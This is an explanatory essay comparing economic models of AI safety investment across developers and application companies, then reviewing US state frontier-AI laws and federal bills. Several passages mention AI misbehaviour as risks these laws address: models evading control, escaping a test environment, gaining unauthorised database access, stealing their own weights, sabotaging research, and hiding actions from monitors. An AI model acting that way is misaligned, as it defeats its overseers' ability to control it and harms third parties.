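The condition for making both companies better off is slightly stricter and also limits how negative h can be. If safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, market incentives may already lead both companies to invest, and floors in the proportions the theorem uses may add no profit.

The journal's version of the backfiring theorem has an error, at least in its notation. As printed, it puts the harmful floor just below the safety the developer would supply with no rule. In the basic case that is 0.25, and a floor there changes nothing, because the finished product reaches 0.50 anyway and the developer would lose money by cutting back. The harmful floors lie just below the safety of the finished product, which is where the preprint's Theorem 3.1 puts them and where the journal's worked example shows the drop. The printed proof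 outline uses the same misplaced floor, so the proof for the simple game is more reliable. It carries over directly to cases in which performance and safety don't affect each other's costs.

To see how common the two effects are, the researchers also solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 revenue shares from 1% to 99%. They kept all costs and prices at 1 and assumed no interaction between performance and safety. They then found the share the companies would agree on under each of the three ways of bargaining.

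At least one pair of floors backfired under all three. But the harmful pairs formed a narrow set and reduced safety only modestly, while the pairs that benefited both companies covered a wider area. Combined profit was highest at an upstream floor of 0.5 and a downstream floor of 1, as in the simple game. These proportions describe one set of costs and prices, and a regulator can't know whether a real market resembles it. Still, they weaken any claim that downstream rules usually backfire. For that to happen, a regulator would have to set the floor just below what the market already supplies and leave the developer free to cut back.

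In the preprint, Laufer and colleagues also varied the interaction term h and found that the companies sometimes divide up the work. When only the application company faced a floor, the developer invested only in performance and left all the safety work to its partner. When only the developer faced a floor and the two kinds of work interfered strongly with each other, the developer supplied safety and the application company supplied performance. The journal article leaves this experiment out of its main text. The result suggests that a rule may change who does the safety work as well as how much of it gets done. This matters much more in medicine than in the game, because in medicine the developer and the software company are good at finding different faults.

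### Older rules and more companies

Since there are few AI rules to study, Laufer and colleagues look for similar behaviour in other industries. One of their cases is the dispute that led to Section 230, the immunity clause for online platforms. In the 1990s the online service Prodigy hired people to moderate its message boards, and a court held it liable for what its users wrote. CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress worried that companies would respond by giving up moderation.

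Like the Prodigy case, the game shows that a poorly designed rule can discourage the effort it was meant to encourage. Prodigy was penalized for its effort, but the developer faces no penalty for investing in safety. It invests less because the other company has to make up the difference.

Gig work is a closer comparison. California's Proposition 22, a ballot measure passed in 2020 after ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent record sums supporting it, classified their drivers as independent contractors and gave them some modest guarantees. The paper also cites Amazon, which relies on outside firms to make deliveries and denies liability when their drivers are involved in fatal crashes, even though investigators have reported that Amazon's own strict policies put those firms under pressure. Some labour regulators have responded with the idea of "joint employment", under which the companies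 that shape a worker's conditions share the duties towards that worker, an arrangement that resembles floors on both companies.

These examples make it plausible that a powerful company will welcome a weak rule that falls on someone else. They don't show backfiring as the researchers define it, because nobody has measured whether drivers or the public would have been safer with no rule.

Competition could change the results too. The mathematics covers one developer and one application company, although the researchers give an example with three application companies, in health care, law and finance. The developer supplies the same level of safety to all three. A safety floor on the application companies alone makes all three products less safe, and floors on both the developer and the application companies avoid this. But the three companies do not compete, because they work in different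 fields.

With several developers, an application company could leave one that had cut its safety work and build on a rival's model. Elation Health's move to Claude shows that switching can be quick. The researchers think that healthy competition among developers could plausibly reduce backfiring, because application companies would look for a supplier that had already done much of the safety work. This requires application companies to know how much safety work each developer has done. In the game they see it exactly, but a medical software company often has to rely on the developer's own account, and a developer that can hide its cutbacks is less likely to lose customers to rivals.

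The model leaves open what happens when application companies compete with one another, or when companies can choose which country's rules to operate under. Even its central result depends on modeling choices, since weak rules do no harm in a rival model by Tsoy.

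## A rival model in which weak rules do no harm

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, models a similar supply chain and finds that weak rules do not backfire. A safety floor below the level the market already supplies changes nothing, and a higher floor makes the product safer until the floor is high enough to drive companies out. In the model, one developer sells to several competing application companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty.

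Tsoy studies ordinary errors like this one, which become rarer with more training, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The results therefore apply better to medical summaries than to the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 covered.

### Safety as training data

The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to buy and trains the model on it.
2. Each application company bargains separately with the developer over an access fee.
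3. Each application company decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The application companies decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

In the two-company game, the revenue share is already fixed when the developer starts work. In the rival model, the developer negotiates after finishing its AI system, and a safer system is worth more to the customer. The two sides split the customer's gains from using the system according to their bargaining power.

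Tsoy measures a product's safety by the useful data behind it. If the developer trains on n data points and the application company adds k, the total is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data is general and only partly relevant to any one customer. When ρ is one half, 16 of the developer's points are worth 4 of the customer's own. (The letters here are Tsoy's and differ from those in the two-company game.)

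Proposition 5.1 gives the amount of data each application company adds:

k = the larger of 0 and T − n^ρ, where T = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

T is the company's target, the total at which it stops buying data. It depends on four things:

- b is what accidents cost the company, per unit it sells, if nobody does any extra safety training.
- β is how quickly data reduces that cost. When β is 1, doubling the data halves it.
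- A is how much profit the company loses when its cost per unit rises, which depends on the size of the market and the strength of competition.
- λ is the price of one data point.

The formula comes from comparing the benefit of one more data point with its price, λ. Each extra point prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so the company stops buying when the next point would save it less than λ. That saving depends only on the total number of points, not on who supplied them. The company therefore buys just enough to bring the total up to T, or nothing if the developer has already supplied that much.

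### A worked case

Tsoy proves these results algebraically and gives no numerical example, so the following figures are a new calculation from the formulas. Four application companies, with bargaining power equal to the developer's, pay a flat subscription. A data point costs an application company 1 and the developer 0.25, and β is 1. Accidents would cost each company 100 with one useful data point and 10 with ten. A model that never caused accidents would be worth 30 to each company. The units are arbitrary.

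| Rule | Useful data from the developer | Data each application company adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Each application company's gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24.25 | 7 |
| Downstream floor of 9 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24.25 | 7 |
| Downstream floor of 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 23.58 | 6.83 |
| Upstream floor worth 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 23.25 | 8 |
| Upstream floor worth 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 7.58 | 10.83 |

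A downstream floor of 9 is just below the market level of 10, where the two-company game would predict harm. The developer could save 3.75 by cutting its data to the minimum. But its four customers would each have to buy three more data points, which would make the model worth less to them. The developer would bear half of that loss through lower fees. That would cost it 6, so it leaves its data unchanged.

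With a downstream floor of 12, each application company buys two more data points and the developer's work stays the same. Proposition 6.1 shows that, in general, a floor above the market level does not reduce anyone's investment. If the developer was already doing all the safety work, such a floor makes it do more.

When an upstream floor requires the developer to supply data worth 6, every customer cuts its own data from 6 to 4, and the product is exactly as safe as before. Proposition 6.2 shows that total safety never falls under this kind of rule, but it rises only if the developer has to exceed the customers' target on its own. In Laufer and colleagues' two-company game, an upstream floor that makes the developer do more always produces a safer product, so a regulator who believed that model would expect more from a moderate upstream rule than one who believed Tsoy's.

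Very strict rules end the market in both models. With the figures above, the developer can no longer recover its costs and leaves if the downstream floor is higher than about 28.6. An upstream floor drives it out at a much lower level, about 13.5, because general data is a poor substitute for the customers' own in this example and the developer would have to buy a great deal of it. If its data carried over better, it could survive a stricter upstream floor. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every floor perfectly, so the formulas don't cover companies that stay in the market and cheat.

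Governments can also change safety indirectly. In this example, fines that doubled the cost of accidents would raise the target from 10 to 14.1, and so would a subsidy that halved the price of the application companies' data. But the subsidy would also cut the developer's useful data from 4 to 2, because the developer's work would then save its customers less money.

### Why the developer supplies too little

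The developer in the worked case buys 16 data points. If it bought 64, it would spend 12 more, and its four customers together would save 16. The industry as a whole would gain, but the developer would receive only half of the savings, or 8, in higher fees, so it doesn't buy the extra data. The customers would gladly pay it more between them, but each negotiates alone, and only after the developer has spent the money.

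An upstream floor can correct this. The fourth row of the table shows a mild case, in which the developer loses 1 and each of its customers gains 1. The benefit is that the same level of safety costs less, so patients or travellers would not notice the difference.

The application companies have the opposite problem. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each buys more data than would maximise the industry's total profit. If the products in the worked case are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the companies would maximise their joint profit at a data level of about 7.1 instead of 10. If customers' gains from cheaper products count as well, the best level is about 10.6.

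Fiercer competition doesn't always make products safer, because it also reduces the profits that make safety worth investing in. With four companies, the target falls as their products become more alike, until similarity reaches about 0.78 on the same scale, and then rises.

Even the figure of 10.6 leaves out the harm from accidents that consumers bear and companies don't pay for. When Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety can rise or fall. More data prevents accidents, but it also makes the product cheaper, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that data can't prevent. A regulator concerned about patients would probably want to limit use in that case, which a safety floor does not do directly.

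The form of the fee also affects the developer's effort. If the developer charged per token (a short piece of text) instead of a flat subscription, its useful data in the worked case would fall from 4 to 3.5. A per-token charge raises the cost of every sale, leaving less profit to share. The products would still reach 10 because the customers would make up the difference.

Tsoy argues that adding rival developers or open-weight models to the market would mostly change the fees. Customers with a good alternative pay less, but the developer still earns more by saving them money, so its investment stays the same. This holds only if there are enough customers. If a rival were ready to build an equally safe model for any one of them, the developer's profit in the worked case would fall from 24.25 to 3.75, and with only one customer the developer would make a loss.

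### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of downstream competition and detailed bargaining. The companies in that model, by Laufer and colleagues, do bargain, but they agree on how to share revenue before either invests. This timing matters more than whether the costs are quadratic.

In the two-company game, the revenue share is already fixed, so a weak downstream floor lets the developer save money at the application company's expense. The developer in Tsoy's model never has this opportunity. Even with no rule, if it cuts back on safety, its customers still bring the product up to their own safety target, at a higher cost. The developer already bears part of that cost through lower fees, so a floor gives it no new reason to cut back.

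The models also differ in how the two companies' work combines. In the two-company game, the application company's first improvements cost little wherever the developer stopped, so it always adds the same amount. In Tsoy's model, the developer uses up the easy gains, so the more the developer does, the less the application company adds, and the product ends at the same total.

A small calculation, which appears in neither paper, separates these differences. It uses the basic two-company game, with every cost and revenue figure set to 1, and changes only the payment. The developer invests first, and the companies then agree on a fixed fee that splits the remaining gain equally. The application company keeps all the revenue and does its own safety work last. Costs still rise with the square of the work, and there is still only one application company.

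With no rule, the developer supplies 0.25 and the application company adds 0.5, which brings the product to 0.75. The revenue is 0.75 and the application company's costs are 0.25, leaving 0.5 to share. The developer receives 0.25, pays 0.0625 for its own work, and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a downstream floor of 0.70. If the developer supplied nothing, the application company would have to add 0.70 at a cost of 0.49. That would leave only 0.21 to share, and the developer would earn 0.105. The developer does better by supplying 0.25 as before, and the same is true for every floor below 0.75. Above that level, it supplies a third of whatever the floor requires, which is more than it would supply with no rule. Changing only the payment therefore stops weak floors from backfiring.

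A model can also keep the fixed revenue share and change how the work adds up. If the application company always tops the product up to the same total, the developer gains nothing by contributing. It therefore contributes nothing with or without a rule, so a weak floor can't make it cut back. However, a developer with very many customers might find it worthwhile to exceed that total alone, and it could then cut back once a floor obliged its customers to do the work. The payment is therefore the more important difference.

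In both models, customers know how much safety work the developer has done. If they didn't, they might pay the same fee for a carelessly trained model as for a carefully trained one, and Tsoy's developer would have little reason to spend money on safety.

### Competition and fine-tuning

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, by Sihan Qian, Amit Mehra and Dengpan Liu, studies a third way of paying the developer. The developer first announces two prices, one for each unit of data that customers use to fine-tune the model and one for each use of the finished version. Two application companies then choose how much data to use before setting their own prices. The paper examines consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, and does not model safety.

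Policies that strengthen price competition, such as a ban on hidden fees, lower prices for buyers but also reduce what a company earns from a better product, so it does less fine-tuning. The developer responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which partly offsets the drop. Buyers still benefit overall when computing and data preparation are expensive, but they end up worse off when these are cheap, because quality falls more. Competition on quality, which regulators can encourage by punishing exaggerated claims about AI products, always helps buyers in this model.

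Companies may also use fine-tuning to make a product safer, and price competition could weaken that work in the same way. This is an inference from the result about quality, and it would not hold if safety were cheap to add or if buyers cared about it more than other features. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that lower prices will come with safer products.

### Which model fits a market

Under either model, a regulator has no reason to set a downstream floor just below current practice, because such a floor is useless in one and may be harmful in the other. Predicting more than this requires some facts about the market.

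Which model fits better depends on when the companies set fees. If a medical software company signs a long contract for a fixed share of its sales, and the developer then decides how much safety work to put into the next version, the two-company game fits better. Tsoy's model fits better if the software company tests finished models and then negotiates. Elation Health tested Claude on primary-care tasks before moving its users to it, which is closer to Tsoy's order of events, although a test of accuracy does not show that safety affected the price. Many developers publish standard prices. OpenAI, for example, has charged $6 per million tokens to fine-tune its Davinci model and $12 per million to use the fine-tuned model. A standard price can still reward safety if a safer model attracts more customers or lets the developer charge more.

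Whether an application company does less safety work when the base model is safer depends on how much its work overlaps with the model developer's. If both companies buy similar data to prevent the same errors, the application company probably does less, as in Tsoy's model. If the developer reduces invented facts while the application company teaches the model a hospital's abbreviations, their work overlaps less, and the application company may do the same amount either way. Note-taking software probably involves both kinds of work. To test this, a regulator could ask vendors what happened to their testing budgets when they changed models.

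*Whether buyers pay for safety.* In the two-company game, safer products bring in more revenue, and in Tsoy's model they save the seller the cost of accidents. A hospital that refuses to renew a contract after a run of wrong drug names creates either incentive. Patients who never learn that a summary was wrong, and bystanders who can't identify the company responsible, don't give the seller any such incentive. Where most of the harm goes unnoticed or falls on outsiders, the market supplies little safety in either model, and a regulator should worry more about setting the floor too low to protect anyone.

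## American laws and bills that bind the largest developers

In the economic models, a regulator can bind either company. American legislators worried about catastrophic harm have mostly chosen to bind the developer. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at the few companies that train the most capable models, and the main proposals in Congress take the same approach.

### Three state laws with one template

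California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new law relies mainly on disclosure and does not ban the release of unreasonably risky models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on July 6, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

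The three laws share most of their wording. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" is a company that trains one. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

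The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for "large" | Same | Same |
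| Every frontier developer | Short public report on each new model; incident reports | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developers also | Published safety plan; results of risk assessments; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus registration every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus yearly registration, a share of the regulator's costs and a yearly independent audit |
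| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Application companies | No duties | No duties | No duties |

A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety plan, known in the statutes as a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides which abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The laws don't set a limit on risk or a standard for safeguards, but a developer that doesn't follow its own plan breaks the law. It may change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification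 within 30 days.

The penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the attorney general can't fine it under these clauses for failing to do so. In California, the smaller company's safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In both California and New York, a company must itself have used enough computing to pass the threshold, so modest fine-tuning of another developer's model doesn't make it a frontier developer. The medical software company and the hospital therefore have no duties under either law.

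None of the three laws covers the wrong drug name either. Even if faulty summaries contributed to the deaths of 60 patients in different hospitals, those deaths would not result from a single incident or from any of the listed kinds of conduct.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and copied another company's database without hurting anyone, the state laws would probably require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This gap matters because models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*. They think California will have to do more to ensure that the government hears enough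 about serious incidents.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. Each year a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can redact the report before publishing it and sending it to the state.

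This audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own plan require, not whether the plan is good, so a company that follows a weak plan could pass. The developer also chooses the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again the next year.

### What Congress is considering

The broadest published bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to its committees on energy and commerce and on science the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the state template, with published safety plans, 72-hour incident reports and an audit clause very close to Illinois's. Unlike that template, it requires companies to report theft of weights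 or loss of control even if no injury results.

The bill also adds a check on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department. The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
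2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

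Unlike the state laws, the bill sets a real safety standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard leaves a lot to judgment, and a very useful model could meet it while carrying considerable risk. The bill doesn't expressly require developers to make the recommended corrections, although the department's rules could.

Fathom, an advocacy group that supports independent verification, praised the bill for creating a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition on expertise could help, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient to the developers who pay them. Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, including those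 for simple carelessness.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill on the same day as Obernolte's (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). In the Senate, majority leader John Thune has been negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had published no text. Anthropic has written its own draft and shared it privately with members of Congress, according to a November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

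| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers, with more duties for the biggest spenders | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing | Developers of the most advanced models | Very large developers, by AI revenue or research spending |
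| Main duties | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, licensed verifiers | Ability to restrict or shut down the model; incident reports within 15 days | Duty of care: design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Testing, safety plans, incident reports, registered outside evaluators |
| How government can stop a model | Commerce Secretary's emergency order | Homeland Security Secretary's order after an incident | Power to block release, open to challenge in court | Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge |
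| State laws | Overrides those on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No general override | Overrides state AI laws; exact scope unsettled | Overrides some on the same three subjects |
| Status | In committee since July 2026 | Introduced July 2026 | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Early private draft in November 2026 |

The bills differ most in how the government can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and it would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The order could last at most 45 days, or less if the developer asked for a hearing and the Secretary decided the matter quickly. The Secretary could replace it with a renewable 90-day final order. Courts could not review the order until it became final, except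 on constitutional claims. Anyone who violated it would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

Anthropic's draft reverses the burden by requiring the department to go to a judge in Washington. The model would presumably stay in use until the judge agreed. This reduces the risk that officials halt a safe model by mistake or for political reasons, but it could be too slow if a model were already helping with an attack. The department would need evidence of a near-term risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, with harm on the same scale as in the state laws.

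The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The bill sets its threshold for a serious incident at ten deaths or $100 million of damage, well below the thresholds in the other proposals, and also counts a model hiding what it is doing from its monitors as a serious incident. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

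An order against a developer would also affect companies that owe nothing under these bills. If the medical software company's model went offline, the company could not produce summaries until it connected another model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer would warn operators and users where practicable, and officials would consider backup systems. A software company would still be wise to test a replacement model in advance.

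Other bills also assume that the developer should carry the duty. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In late June 2026, Moran also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

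### Thresholds for companies and for models

Most of these texts combine a test of the model with a test of the company, and small differences in wording change who they cover. The state laws use total revenue. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, on which its draft builds, required either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

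The first three companies in the examples below have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. Their yearly figures have been steady for three years.

| Hypothetical company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer with $10 billion in AI revenue and $8 billion in AI spending a year | All duties | All duties, including verification | Covered | Covered |
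| Retailer with $20 billion in sales, none from AI, and $200 million in AI spending a year | All duties | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Research laboratory with no revenue and $2 billion in AI spending a year | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered | Not covered |
| Medical software company earning $600 million a year from a product built on another developer's model | No duties | No duties | Not covered | Possibly covered |

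The research laboratory is the most worrying case because it might have one of the strongest models in the world. The state laws would require little more from it than a short report on release and notice of serious incidents, with no civil penalty for failing to provide them. Anthropic's "either/or" test would cover the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act does penalise smaller frontier developers, but because the laboratory doesn't meet its "both" test, the bill wouldn't require it to have a safety plan.

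The Kill Switch Act, in the last row, is aimed at developers but might also reach companies that have not trained a model. It covers a company that operates a system incorporating an expensive model, offers the technology through a hosted service and earns at least $500 million from it. A very successful application company might meet all these conditions. It could shut down its own product but not the underlying model, so the rule would need to say whether that is enough.

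There is a good argument for regulating companies instead of single models. A compute threshold classifies a model by the computing power used to train it, but the developer may later make the model more dangerous by giving it better tools or a little more training. The developer may also have dozens of models, some never released, and its security, staff and willingness to delay a launch affect all of them. Revenue and spending are easier to check in advance than the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 directs state officials to prefer definitions that companies can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify.

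A company test alone would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and it might burden a rich company whose model could not hurt anyone. Keeping both tests avoids the second problem but not the first. SB 53's drafters acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may later pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

### The case for binding a few companies

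All these laws and bills are based on the assumption that the companies able to train the strongest models are best placed to prevent a catastrophe. Rep. Jay Obernolte has said that his bill concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models, according to his office.

The assumption that developers should carry safety duties is strongest for models that never leave the developer. If a model steals its own weights or sabotages research inside the laboratory, there is no application company, hospital or customer to hold responsible. The state laws reflect this by calling for regular summaries from large developers of the risks from internal use. Developers can also test for dangerous abilities before anyone else has access, and a safeguard in the model protects every product built on it, at least while the developer controls access. Regulators would also have only a handful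 of companies to watch.

Much of the case against these laws is that safeguards on the leading developers may delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, because advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. The delay is much more useful if governments and software companies use it to fix weaknesses. A state attorney general may also find it hard to enforce these laws against a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights.

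Another weakness is that the developer sees little of how people use its model. An application company with a few thousand customers may notice an odd pattern of requests about water treatment plants before the developer does, particularly if the requests pass through the application company's own software. None of the state laws requires the application company to tell anyone. A duty to pass on such warnings would add little work and would not weaken the developer's duties.

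Because these laws focus on catastrophe, they also leave ordinary harm to other laws. That division is reasonable because the risks are different, but a reader who sees a headline about a state's "AI safety law" could easily assume that it protects patients from faulty medical summaries. The laws also leave existing duties unchanged. The New York act expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, so the developer could still blame an application company. This preserves an ordinary defence and doesn't move any duty to downstream companies.

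### What the incentive models predict

The state laws require a developer to describe its safety work and follow its own plan, but they set no minimum safety standard, so the developer decides how strict the plan is. A company worried about fines may therefore promise less. Having to justify the change in public may discourage the more visible companies from weakening their plans, but a plan worded vaguely from the start would attract less attention.

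Real customers, unlike those in the economic models, often don't know how much safety work a developer has done, and disclosure could help them choose a safer developer. But the reports concern weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, and a medical software company, for example, has little reason to pay more for a model that gives less help with nerve agents. Regulators, journalists and the developers' own employees are more likely to act on the reports.

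In both economic models, a minimum safety requirement for upstream developers also changes nothing if it is at or below current practice. SB 53's findings state that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore probably required little new from the most careful companies at first. But it makes it harder for them to stop, which would matter if competition began to put pressure on safety budgets. The models don't capture this because they include only one round of decisions.

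The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large", and less than an hour's revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that went a year without a required safety plan could owe $365 million. Under the state laws, embarrassment may deter developers more than the fines do, but only if someone discovers the violations.

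A stricter minimum safety standard for developers would probably make products safer at the developer's expense, as in the two-company game. In Tsoy's model, application companies may offset a moderate standard by doing less safety work themselves. That is less likely for catastrophic risks, because few of these companies do any safety work on biological weapons that they could cut. Neither model can show how strict the standard should be, because their main results leave out harm to outsiders.

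Both models also treat safety as a single quantity. Developers do several kinds of safety work, and a strict rule about only one might lead them to move staff from medical accuracy to weapons testing. Work on one kind might also help the other, for example if better monitoring of a model's behaviour caught both kinds of problem. To find out, a regulator could ask developers how their budgets for reducing ordinary errors changed after the rule took effect.

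### Why a developer would propose a rule for itself

The two-company game predicts that a developer will favour strict rules on application companies, but Anthropic's draft puts the duties on developers, including Anthropic itself. Several explanations are possible, and they can all be partly true.

*The rule may cost Anthropic little.* Baker Botts notes that the draft borrows language from California's law, which already binds Anthropic. If Anthropic already does most of what the draft requires, complying would cost it almost nothing, while less careful rivals would have to spend more. The two-company game has only one developer, so it doesn't include this motive to raise rivals' costs.

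A large developer may want a single national rule. Complying with one federal law is cheaper than complying with three state laws, and more states may pass their own. The draft federal law would also stop states from going further on the subjects it covers. For a company that expects stricter state laws, this could be worth more than the federal duties cost.

Anthropic may want limits on the government. In June 2026, federal restrictions on foreign users led it to withdraw two models from everyone. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to go through a judge and cite a risk from a narrow list. Depending on the final wording, that could make a repeat of the June episode much harder. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which binds even the President where the reason for acting is an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Act gives the Commerce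 Secretary far more power to act without a court.

*It may be worried about the danger.* A company's leaders can want to avoid a catastrophe for reasons other than profit. If they believe safety work makes them fall behind less careful competitors, a rule that binds everyone lets them do more of it. This resembles the commitment problem in the two-company game, except that here the companies are rival developers.

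*It may be trying to hold back newcomers.* This explanation is less convincing because small companies are exempt. But the spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory that had not yet earned much, the kind of competitor an established developer might fear. The test also closes the gap in the state laws, so it is hard to object to it on safety grounds.

All four explanations would lead to much the same draft, so its text can't show which is right. A more useful test would be whether the company still supported the duties if Congress removed the override of state laws and the limits on federal agencies. Legislators don't need to know the company's motives to adopt the testing and reporting duties, and they can decide separately whether a judge should have to approve every intervention.

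### What a federal law would remove

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, and incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous. A court might read it to cover anything beyond the federal act, which would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but a state would argue that duties already in force aren't new. The sponsors plainly want the broader reading, because they describe the bill as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules. Whistleblower protections would probably survive either way, since they fall outside the areas the clause covers.

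The clause protects more companies than the bill regulates. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, with no size threshold, while the bill's duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a small company trained a dangerous model with less computing than that, none of the bill's duties would apply to it, and California could not make it publish a safety plan or submit to an audit. The clause would also block some of the additional legislation that SB 53's findings foresee. The Commerce Department couldn't fill the gap by lowering the thresholds, because the bill allows it only to raise them.

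States would keep the power to regulate organisations that use AI, protect children, control government purchasing and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. This could steer them towards rules on hospitals and software companies, which can backfire in the two-company game if legislators set the standard slightly too low. The effect is limited, because a state could probably still require developers to test the accuracy of medical summaries, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. It is less clear that a state could require incident reporting, because the clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and a developer could argue that this includes false diagnoses.

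### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

A disclosure law may still be valuable as preparation for later legislation. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. Companies disclose what they do and officials check it, which gives later legislators more evidence to work with. They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last.

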